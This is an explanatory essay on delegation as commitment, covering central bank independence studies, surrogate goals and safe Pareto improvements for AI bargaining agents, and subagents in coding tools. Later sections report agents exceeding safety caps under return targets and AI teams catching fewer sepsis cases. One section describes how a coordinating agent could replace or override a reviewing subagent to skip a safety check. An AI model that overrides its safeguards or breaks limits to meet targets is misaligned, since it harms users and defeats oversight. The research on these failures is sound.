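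A society's dislike of inflation could produce the correlation even if delegation worked. In the earlier example, the best banker has a b of about 0.76 for a society with a λ of 2, and 0.5 for a society with a λ of 1. The second society dislikes inflation more, so it has both the stricter banker and the lower inflation. But the banker lowers inflation in both societies, since it would otherwise average 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Posen's objection is more serious because it implies that the same law would achieve little in a country where nobody powerful supported it.

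Another weakness of the early data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, is that some studies combine periods of fixed and flexible exchange rates. A central bank that has to keep its currency at a fixed rate has much less control over inflation, whatever its legal powers.

Newer studies reduce some of these problems by following countries over time. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, extended an index of legal independence to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. Romelli counted 35 reforms after 2016 that raised independence and 7 that lowered it, according to IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied reforms in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that greater independence improved monetary discipline and credibility, most of all in democracies.

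Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that greater central bank independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. According to a summary of the research from SUERF, a European forum for monetary economics, inflation also becomes less persistent, and the long-run effect is larger in developing countries.

Other researchers disagree about where independence lowers inflation. Nagel cites one study that found an effect only in developing economies and another that found it only in advanced ones. When Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan let the effect vary by country in a sample of more than 100, it was significant in only a minority of them. Nagel still concludes that independence lowers inflation, citing reviews that include a 2010 meta-analysis by the same two economists. He says the effect is often smaller in studies that allow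 for other causes, but remains significant. Nagel is a central bank president and so has an interest in this conclusion, but his survey includes results that complicate it.

All of this research tests the effect of legal protection. A reform can change the law without changing the banker's preferences, so even a clear effect on inflation would not show that the banker has to be more conservative than society.

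### What happens when politicians interfere

Studies of political pressure can hold the law constant. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 to count more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160 and Clinton had 6. Not every meeting or call is an attempt to influence policy, so Drechsel relied on a well-documented case. In late 1971, Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and Burns reportedly gave in. Drechsel assumed that pressure was the main reason contact increased in late 1971, and used a statistical model to look for other periods in which more contact came with lower interest rates and rising prices.

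Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. There is little sign that output rises or unemployment falls. Barro and Gordon's model likewise predicts inflation without extra output when people expect the policymaker to give in.

The method assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so the evidence is the size and duration of the increase. The results are similar when Drechsel also uses President Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s. The estimated rise in prices is larger when the model includes newspaper coverage of the pressure. Pressure also raises expected inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does. The last two results suggest that people respond to what they learn about the bank's independence as well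 as to interest rates.

Pressure does not always have this effect. Nagel describes a study by the Bundesbank economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau of how markets reacted to President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve after he returned to office in 2025. Yields on government bonds fell, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. But share prices and the dollar also fell, gold rose, and market measures of expected inflation declined slightly if they moved at all. Frankovic and Karau think investors were more worried about American institutions in general. Because the study covers market reactions, it cannot show how the pressure will affect inflation in the long run.

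### Who gets the job

Governments can also influence a bank by choosing its governor. Ioannidou and colleagues studied 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, rating each governor's independence from the government using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. They found that appointments became more political after reforms. Laws meant to protect governors were associated with more political appointments where the bank had also gained control of monetary policy. They describe this as a possible "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control turn to another. The tendency was weaker in countries joining the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund.

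Inflation was about 0.46 percentage points lower under a governor who was one standard deviation more independent. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that high inflation may itself lead governments to make political appointments, so they also looked at market reactions in an 11-day window around each announcement. A similar increase in independence raised the return on government bonds by 0.12 per cent over that window, so investors seem to have expected the choice of governor to matter.

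Political appointees may differ from other governors in their loyalty to the government and in their views on policy. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, tried to separate the two. They studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024 and judged from news reports that 50 were politically motivated. They also classified governors by their views. Orthodox governors prefer conventional tools and keep monetary policy separate from government finance, while unorthodox ones are more willing to experiment or to help finance the government.

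In the two years after a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. The researchers compared these cases with countries that had no recent change of governor. They also measured how much forecasters raised their predictions when inflation was one percentage point higher than expected:

| How the governor was appointed | Rise in inflation expected one year ahead | Rise in inflation expected three years ahead | Long-term expected inflation in the two years after the appointment |
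|---|---|---|---|
| Without a political motive | 0.36 | 0.06 | No change |
| With a political motive, orthodox views | 0.45 | 0.03 | No change |
| With a political motive, unorthodox views | 0.94 | 0.20 | About 1 percentage point higher |

The governor's views therefore seem to matter more for long-term expectations than the political motive does. This is some of the best evidence for the part of Rogoff's argument about preferences, although it shows the harm from a governor who is too tolerant of inflation rather than the benefit of one who is stricter than society.

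Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less to inflation. For each extra point of expected inflation, they predicted that most governors would raise interest rates by about 0.73 points, compared with 0.59 for orthodox political appointees and 0.49 for unorthodox ones. But when Bolhuis and colleagues compared different forecasters' predictions for the same country at the same time, the difference between orthodox appointees and most governors was close to zero.

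There are reasons for caution. Only 18 of the political appointees were unorthodox, and the researchers classified each governor's views using news from his or her whole term, so a governor who let inflation rise may have been more likely to get the unorthodox label. The political changes were also concentrated in a few countries, and the share of such changes in a country had almost no relation to its score for legal independence.

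Bolhuis and colleagues, unlike Drechsel, found that output grew faster for a time, but forecasts of long-term growth did not rise. The studies differ in many ways, since one follows a single country for decades and the other follows many countries for two years after a new governor's appointment. Neither suggests that interference makes a country richer in the long run. Both concern the level of output, so they do not test Rogoff's prediction that a stricter banker makes output more variable.

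### The effect of a published target

Low inflation may be partly due to targets. Debelle and Fischer distinguish a bank's freedom to choose its goals (goal independence) from its freedom to choose how to pursue them (instrument independence). They divided the legal provisions along these lines and compared 17 industrial countries. Considered alone, a legal duty to pursue monetary stability was associated with inflation about 4.3 percentage points lower. After accounting for the bank's control over its instruments, the difference was about 2.3 points, and each additional provision giving the bank such control was associated with inflation about 1 point lower. Rules about appointments had no significant effect.

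These estimates are imprecise because they cover so few countries. They suggest that a clear goal and the freedom to pursue it matter more than formal rules about who appoints the governor, which fits the later finding that governments can evade those rules. But they do not separate the effect of a target from the effect of the banker's preferences. A law that tells a bank to care mainly about inflation gives it a goal, and may also make it behave like Rogoff's conservative banker.

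Ioannidou and colleagues found that markets reacted more strongly to the choice of governor in countries that had no explicit inflation target and were not in the euro area. Where such a constraint exists, investors seem to care less about what the governor wants. A target may therefore partly replace the banker's own dislike of inflation, which Rogoff relied on. Svensson proposed setting the target below the inflation rate society wants, but this is unnecessary if the bank does not want to push output above its sustainable level.

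In his 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle explains why the effects of inflation targets and central bank independence are hard to separate. Many countries adopted both at about the same time, when China's growing role in world trade was also holding prices down. Britain introduced its target a few years before it made the Bank of England independent in 1997. Between mid-2010 and mid-2012, British inflation stayed above target, but people did not come to expect high inflation and wages rose slowly. Debelle thinks expectations would probably have risen in earlier decades. But by 2010 Britain had both a target and an independent bank, and he finds it difficult to say how much each contributed to keeping expectations steady.

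## Giving an AI delegate goals its principal does not hold

A government that wants a conservative central banker has to find one, and it can't be sure what a candidate wants. The user or developer of an AI system may instead be able to write preferences into its instructions or train them into the model. The delegate could then have goals that hardly any human agent would have, such as a strong wish that a rival not burn its own money.

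According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work from 2016 proposed giving AI systems goals that their principals do not hold. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A surrogate goal is an added goal that doesn't matter to the principal and draws threats away from what the principal cares about.

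### How a harmless threat replaces a harmful one

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $200, while the advertisements would cost Bob $500. Bob's agent is unsure whether Alice means it and gives in 60 per cent of the time. Alice carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses.

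Now suppose Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will respond the same way.

| Alice's threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To spend $100 on advertisements | $80 | $380 |
| To burn $100 | $80 | $180 |

Bob loses the market just as often. Baumann stresses that a surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that someone carries out, and that it does not prevent extortion.

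Alice loses nothing by the change, so she has no reason to oppose it. If Bob's agent were instead certain to refuse every threat, she would lose her $80. Baumann worries that threateners might punish people for adopting such a policy by harming something those people actually value. Bob could also pay Alice to leave him alone, but he would then have to estimate how much she could otherwise get out of him, which a surrogate goal does not require.

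With these numbers Alice is indifferent between the two threats, so she might still threaten to advertise. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat. If it gave in 55 per cent of the time, Alice would earn only $65 from the threat. But if she overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened to advertise anyway, Bob's average loss would rise from $380 to $390.

Bob also has a reason to take the decision back from the agent. Once Alice has threatened to burn her own money, he would do best to overrule the agent and refuse, because burning it would not harm him. If Alice expects him to do this, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. A surrogate goal therefore works only if Alice knows about it and believes Bob will leave the agent in charge.

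### Choosing a surrogate goal

Baumann's example is an agent that gives itself a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres do not normally exist, so the aversion would not affect the agent's everyday choices. The agent could also limit the aversion to spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. It would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

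A threatener who wants to apply more pressure might threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal together. Baumann suggests making the agent's aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that the threatener can apply more pressure by threatening to create a bigger sphere instead.

The two threats should also be about equally attractive to make. If platinum became cheap, or if the law punished death threats but not threats to make spheres, the surrogate goal would invite more extortion. Burning $100 avoids part of this problem because it always costs $100. But a key obstacle, according to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

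If the threatener thinks the new goal is a trick, the agent is no worse off, because it still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against that goal in the same way. But an agent that has the new goal has a reason to hide it, since advertising it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. A developer could also build the goal in from the start, and a rival might be able to verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

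Once the agent cares about platinum spheres, it may not want to keep that goal. It could protect itself by adding a second surrogate goal or deleting the first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, argued that this problem defeats the approach. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, but accepts that nobody knows how to arrange this without blocking changes that later turn out to be useful.

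### A dispute over a desert

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done, so the principals do not have to predict how their delegates will play.

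In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to claim the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair:

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, claims | Bobbesia: army, yields | Bobbesia: no army, claims | Bobbesia: no army, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, claims | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
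| Army, yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, claims | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yields | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other country does, so both delegates raise one. If both then claim the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. Each delegate wants the other to yield, but nothing in the game determines which one should.

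The countries can instead tell their delegates to raise no army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as worth −3 to each side. The delegates then face the same four pairs of payoffs as two armed delegates did, and Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to make the same choices. If armed delegates would have gone to war, the unarmed delegates both make claims, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, both countries get what they would have got with armed delegates.

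The size of the gain depends on how often the delegates would have clashed. If each claims the desert a quarter of the time, there is a war one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the delegates would never have clashed, the new instructions leave both countries' payoffs unchanged.

The agreement needs the artificial penalty for an unarmed clash as well as the ban on armies, to keep each side's bargaining position as it was. Without the penalty, the delegates would value an unarmed clash at its real payoff of 1, so both would always claim the desert and each country would get exactly 1. Aliceland would reject that agreement if it had expected Bobbesia to yield, because it would be giving up a payoff of 2.

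### Instructions that depend on each other

A country that disarmed alone would get −5, so each country's instructions must apply only if the other country's instructions match. Computer programs that can read each other's code could check for such a match. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program, which game theorists call a program equilibrium.

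In the desert dispute, each program would follow the new instructions if the other did the same, and would otherwise raise an army and claim the desert. If the instructions were hidden, neither program could check the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a program equilibrium can support any safe Pareto improvement if the original delegation gives each principal at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

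Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and work on one of two projects. The first robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal but have it value the two projects as it would if it were stealing. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. If the robots would have settled on the first project, for example, their owners' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

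The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if labels influence the delegates. Schelling showed that people often coordinate on an option because it stands out, and a delegate might behave differently when its instructions no longer contain the word "army". Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting interests of their own. Rogoff's government looks for a banker who already disagrees with it, whereas these countries need delegates who will adopt whatever values they are given.

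Principals who do make predictions might still worry that offering a compromise weakens their position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first principal gets 3 from meeting in slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second principal's payoffs are the reverse. Both get 1 from slot 3, and neither gets anything if the assistants disagree. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. The principals can add a routine that moves the meeting to slot 3 if both assistants insist. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each principal does at least as well with some routine of this kind as without one, as long as it is sure that the other side won't punish it for using the routine.

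### Selling the risk of a clash

The desert example depends on an option, disarming, that the delegates would never have chosen by themselves. Many games have no such option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that principals in these games can often use promises to pay each other or an outsider instead. Promises to destroy some of their own winnings can also make new improvements possible, but only in games that have such an option.

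Paying an outsider works in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, they crash and each gets −9. Suppose the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and then both really swerve, whatever they wrote. They settle up as follows:

- If both wrote "swerve", nobody pays anything, and each keeps 3.
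- If only one wrote "dare", the other pays that driver 2, so they end up with 5 and 1.
- If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to an investor, so each ends up with −9.

The drivers face the same payoffs as before and so should make the same choices, but an investor now receives 24 whenever the drivers would have crashed. The drivers can sell the right to this payment in advance. If the investor expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, the right is worth about 0.67. The drivers share the price, which raises each driver's average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.

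The drivers must not learn the price before they write, because the price would show how likely the investor thought a crash was. They also must not commit to "dare" before the sale, because doing so would raise the price. The arrangement is safe only for the drivers, since the investor is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Improvements were much more common and larger when agreements like the drivers' also included payments between the players. But the payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift the gains from one side to the other.

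### Testing surrogate goals in language models

A language model might not respond to a harmless threat as it would to a real one, even if instructed to. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested this on 101 scenarios, which they generated with GPT-4 and then checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario has three versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for an entry in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in one version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. The third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

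They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. These models are far weaker than today's, so the size of the effects may have changed.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer threats to burn money as it answers real threats.
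- A three-step method asks the model whether a text contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text.
- A variant of the three-step method uses a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the delegate model, which makes the final decision, never sees the harmless threat. It therefore can't depart from the plan by refusing on the grounds that burning money would not hurt the user.

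The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and squared the difference between how often the model gave in to the real threat and to the harmless one. Rates of 20 and 50 per cent, for example, would give 0.09. They averaged the squared differences over the scenarios and subtracted an estimate of the part due to chance. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

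Fine-tuning matched the responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same for every model, but GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Of the three methods, only the simple prompt detectably changed how models responded to real threats.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. They then measured how much each method changed the model's choices:

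| Method | Approximate change in choices when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning before the answer | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability scores. The researchers favour the three-step method because it responds almost as well to harmless threats and does the least damage elsewhere.

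The experiment shows that a developer can make a model treat two threats alike. It had no real threatener, so it could not show whether a rival would choose the harmless threat. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing, whereas a real agent might answer a hostile advertising campaign with its own advertisements. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

The researchers also partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added detailed instructions on when giving in was sensible. If other people know that an agent never gives in, and stop making threats as a result, its principal has no use for a surrogate goal.

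### An AI that cannot defect

A developer can also commit a delegate by removing one of its options. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI they choose. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unrestricted AI can also defect. Each person sees the other's choice of AI before the game starts.

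In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, so they prefer to cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to do so, but they can't see who shares their preferences.

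Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they expect too little cooperation to cooperate themselves, so everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. A moral AI changes this because its user no longer has to prove good intentions. A conditional cooperator using an unrestricted AI will cooperate with a moral AI, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to that person and defecting is worth 5.

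In equilibrium, 60 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI. The rest keep an unrestricted one, which lets them cooperate with moral AIs and protects them from selfish people. Both choices give conditional cooperators an average payoff of 2, including the extra value they place on cooperation. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because they can get 5 by defecting against someone who has chosen it.

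The trouble is that selfish people earn more. Leaving out the extra value of cooperation, the average payoffs are:

| Conditional cooperators' share of the population | Share of them who choose the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 70 per cent | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 33 per cent | 60 per cent | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.02 | 1.40 |
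| 17 per cent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread over time if the people who hold them earn more. Conditional cooperators earn less than others when the moral AI is available, so their share falls from a third towards a sixth, where nobody wants the moral AI any more and everybody defects again. Without the moral AI, everyone would have earned 1 and the share would have stayed at a third.

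Ao and Wu contrast this with an argument by Dan Hendrycks that AI systems with moral constraints will lose out because they have fewer options. In their model, the constraint makes the moral AI worth having, and it disappears only because the population changes. People's preferences would probably shift slowly, perhaps over years or generations, whereas AI products change within months, so a developer could alter the constraint long before the population had finished changing. The model also leaves out reputation, which could make exploiting other people less profitable.

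### When the restriction is hidden, leaky or avoidable

The moral AI is less useful if people can only sometimes see which AI the other side is using. Its user always has to cooperate but gains from the commitment only when the other person knows about it. With the same payoffs and a 50 per cent chance that the other person sees the AI, nobody adopts the moral AI once the share of conditional cooperators falls to a third. Lower visibility thus reduces cooperation now but preserves more of the preferences that support it.

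Occasional failures of the restriction have the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to defect one time in five, and the other side knows this but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with it, and its user can sometimes avoid being exploited. The moral AI therefore stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 14 per cent instead of 17. Ao and Wu proved this only for restrictions that fail fairly rarely, less than a third of the time in this example.

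The best result comes from letting people refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish people choose it too, because otherwise they would have nobody to deal with. Everyone earns 3, and neither kind of preference has an advantage. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more. If refusing to deal gives a payoff of only 0.5, these equilibria can exist even when conditional cooperators make up less than a sixth of the population.

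### The restrictions that developers already set

A user who tells an AI agent to be honest can withdraw the instruction later, but a restriction set by the developer is harder to escape. Ao and Wu compare the policies of four developers. OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither users nor businesses building on its models can override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has "hard constraints" alongside behaviour that customers can change. Google lets developers who use Gemini adjust the filters for some kinds of harmful content but always blocks certain core harms. xAI's policy puts more emphasis on user control, within legal and safety limits.

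These restrictions can commit a user only in the situations they cover. A rule against helping with serious harm, for example, does not stop an agent from breaking a promise to a supplier. A user who finds that a restriction works against them can also switch to another company's model, unless the other side refuses to deal with that model.

The other side also has to know which rules apply. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which AI agents publish a card with details such as their provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what an agent will refuse to do. A supplier could look up the published rules for a named model, but would still have to trust that the model follows them and that the card is accurate.

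### What people ask machines to do

Ao and Wu assume that people have the same preferences whether they act themselves or through a machine, but experiments suggest that delegation can change what people ask for. In a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, which Ao and Wu describe, people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or examples to learn from than when they had to specify each action. The machines were also much more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions.

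The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also reports experiments in which delegation made dishonesty more likely and people preferred their agents to cheat covertly. It predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people use more AI delegates, because developers currently design these systems to please their users.

Like the thugs whom Schelling's extortionists hired, an AI delegate may do things that its principal would be unwilling to do, even if nobody chose it for its ruthlessness. A manager who would never order an agent to lie to customers might still give it a sales target that it can reach only by lying. A human agent might refuse to lie, which would protect customers even if the manager never asked for honesty. With an AI agent, that protection depends on how the developer trained and restricted the model.

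## What an AI that instructs subagents can commit to

An AI agent with a large task can also delegate, by starting other agents, called subagents, and giving each of them part of the work. In principle, the first agent could commit itself to a plan through the instructions it gives a subagent, much as a government can by delegating to a central banker. Whether this works depends on who can see or change the instructions, whether the subagent follows them, and whether the first agent would otherwise abandon the plan.

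### How an agent starts a subagent

The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, work in similar ways. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a prompt describing the subtask. According to Anthropic, the main agent passes on nothing else, so the prompt has to include any file names, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.) The subagent works separately and returns only its final message, so the main agent does not see its intermediate steps.

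A user or the main agent can also write standing instructions for a subagent in a file. The file can limit the subagent's tools and specify which model it runs on. OpenAI's *Subagents* includes a sample file for a reviewer that can read code but not change it.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent can still stop a subagent after delegating to it, resume it later, or send it new directions mid-task, which the subagent treats as normal instructions. But the main agent cannot approve a permission request on the user's behalf or restart a subagent that the user has stopped. The user can also limit how many subagents run at once and how much they spend. The software enforces these limits whatever the main agent decides, whereas a written instruction to delegate less only influences its decisions.

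### Whether the agent will be tempted

Some evidence suggests that agents drop safeguards while pursuing a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that deadlines, small budgets and unreliable tools can lead agents to put finishing the task ahead of safety rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings and found violation rates of 10 to 30 per cent even when nobody asked or pressed the models to break a safety limit. In one comparison, every model refused an outright request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it when they were instead given a return target to meet.

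These results do not establish time inconsistency, because the models may never have planned to respect the limit. To test for it, researchers would have to ask an agent early in a task what it wants to happen near the deadline, and then compare that with what it does. Its preferences could plausibly shift in between. Mazyaki and colleagues found that prompts can change how models weigh earlier and later rewards, and messages about an approaching deadline might have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

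### An illustration with a reviewing subagent

Suppose a coordinating agent has to release some software on Friday. A full check would find and fix any serious flaw, but the delay would cause a loss of 10. An undetected flaw would later cause a loss of 60. Half of all releases are risky, with a 30 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and half are minor, with a 10 per cent chance. Skipping the check therefore causes an average loss of 18 for a risky release and 6 for a minor one.

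On Monday the delay and the damage are both in the future, and the coordinator weighs them equally. It plans to check risky releases and let minor ones through. But on Friday the delay is immediate and the damage is still in the future, so the coordinator counts the damage at half its value. For a risky release, the delay now counts as 10 and the damage as 9, so the coordinator skips the check.

The coordinator could prevent this on Monday by letting a reviewing subagent decide whether the release goes ahead. If the reviewer runs on the same model and knows about the deadline, it will also give future damage half weight. Instructing it to give safety twice as much weight would cancel this out.

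| Who decides on Friday | Risky release | Minor release | Average loss at Monday's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator, or a reviewer with the same weights | No check | No check | 12 |
| A reviewer that gives safety twice the weight | Check | No check | 8 |
| A reviewer that gives safety four times the weight | Check | Check | 10 |

The reviewer in the middle row does exactly what the coordinator wanted on Monday, so it resembles a successor with frozen weights. The one in the last row puts too much weight on one goal, as Rogoff's banker can, and so delays minor releases for no good reason.

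### When the coordinator can replace the reviewer

On Friday the coordinator would gain 1 by releasing the risky software without a check, so it will remove the reviewer if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 1.

In Claude Code, overriding a reviewer can take the coordinator almost no effort. The coordinator could send the reviewer new directions, or start another reviewer with instructions to approve everything. If it can edit the reviewer's file, it could change the instructions for the next reviewer it starts. It could also ignore the reviewer's report and release the software itself. Writing in the reviewer's prompt that it can block a release doesn't prevent the coordinator from doing any of this.

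Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that gives agents slightly more independence. A team member can refuse the lead agent's request to shut down, but the lead could start a replacement, and it sometimes declares the work finished too early. Team members can also be required to submit a plan before they start work. This step does not restrain them, because the software approves the plan immediately without the lead reviewing it, though the usual permission checks still apply to what they do next.

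The reviewer has real power if someone other than the coordinator protects it. A user can install a script that runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete and can block the attempt. If the script requires the reviewer's approval, and the coordinator can neither edit the script nor fake the approval, the release has to wait. An organisation can also install its own reviewer, which takes precedence over any other with the same name. The coordinator could still start a reviewer under a different name, so the script would have to require approval from the official one.

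The user or the organisation then makes the commitment, and all the coordinator can do on Monday is ask for it. McCallum's objection applies to the user and the organisation too, because a user who badly wants the software on Friday can switch off the script.

As in Lohmann's model, a moderate penalty for replacing the reviewer can be better than a prohibitive one if the reviewer is too strict. Suppose the coordinator loses 2 by replacing the reviewer, perhaps because it has to justify the change to the user. The coordinator would keep the strictest reviewer for a risky release, where it would gain only 1 from a replacement, but would replace the reviewer for a minor release, where it would gain 7. The average loss at Monday's values would be 9, compared with 10 if nobody could replace the reviewer.

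### Who can see the instructions

Nobody else has to know about the reviewer, because the coordinator is only trying to bind itself. It would be harder to convince a supplier's agent that a purchasing subagent will never pay more than a certain price.

Claude Code stores a record of each subagent's work on the user's side, where the supplier normally can't read it. The supplier would need someone independent to confirm what the instructions are and prevent changes to them until the negotiation ends.

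### What a safety lead achieves

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent in a team has special responsibility for safety. They compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each version of each programming task about 30 times.

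In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget could cover treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

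Teams chose less safety than single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points lower for two other models, and only 1 and 5 points lower for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task did not predict its results on the other.

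The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager appointed a programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
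|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. The safety lead and the document each helped some models much more than others. The group chat did not help consistently, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

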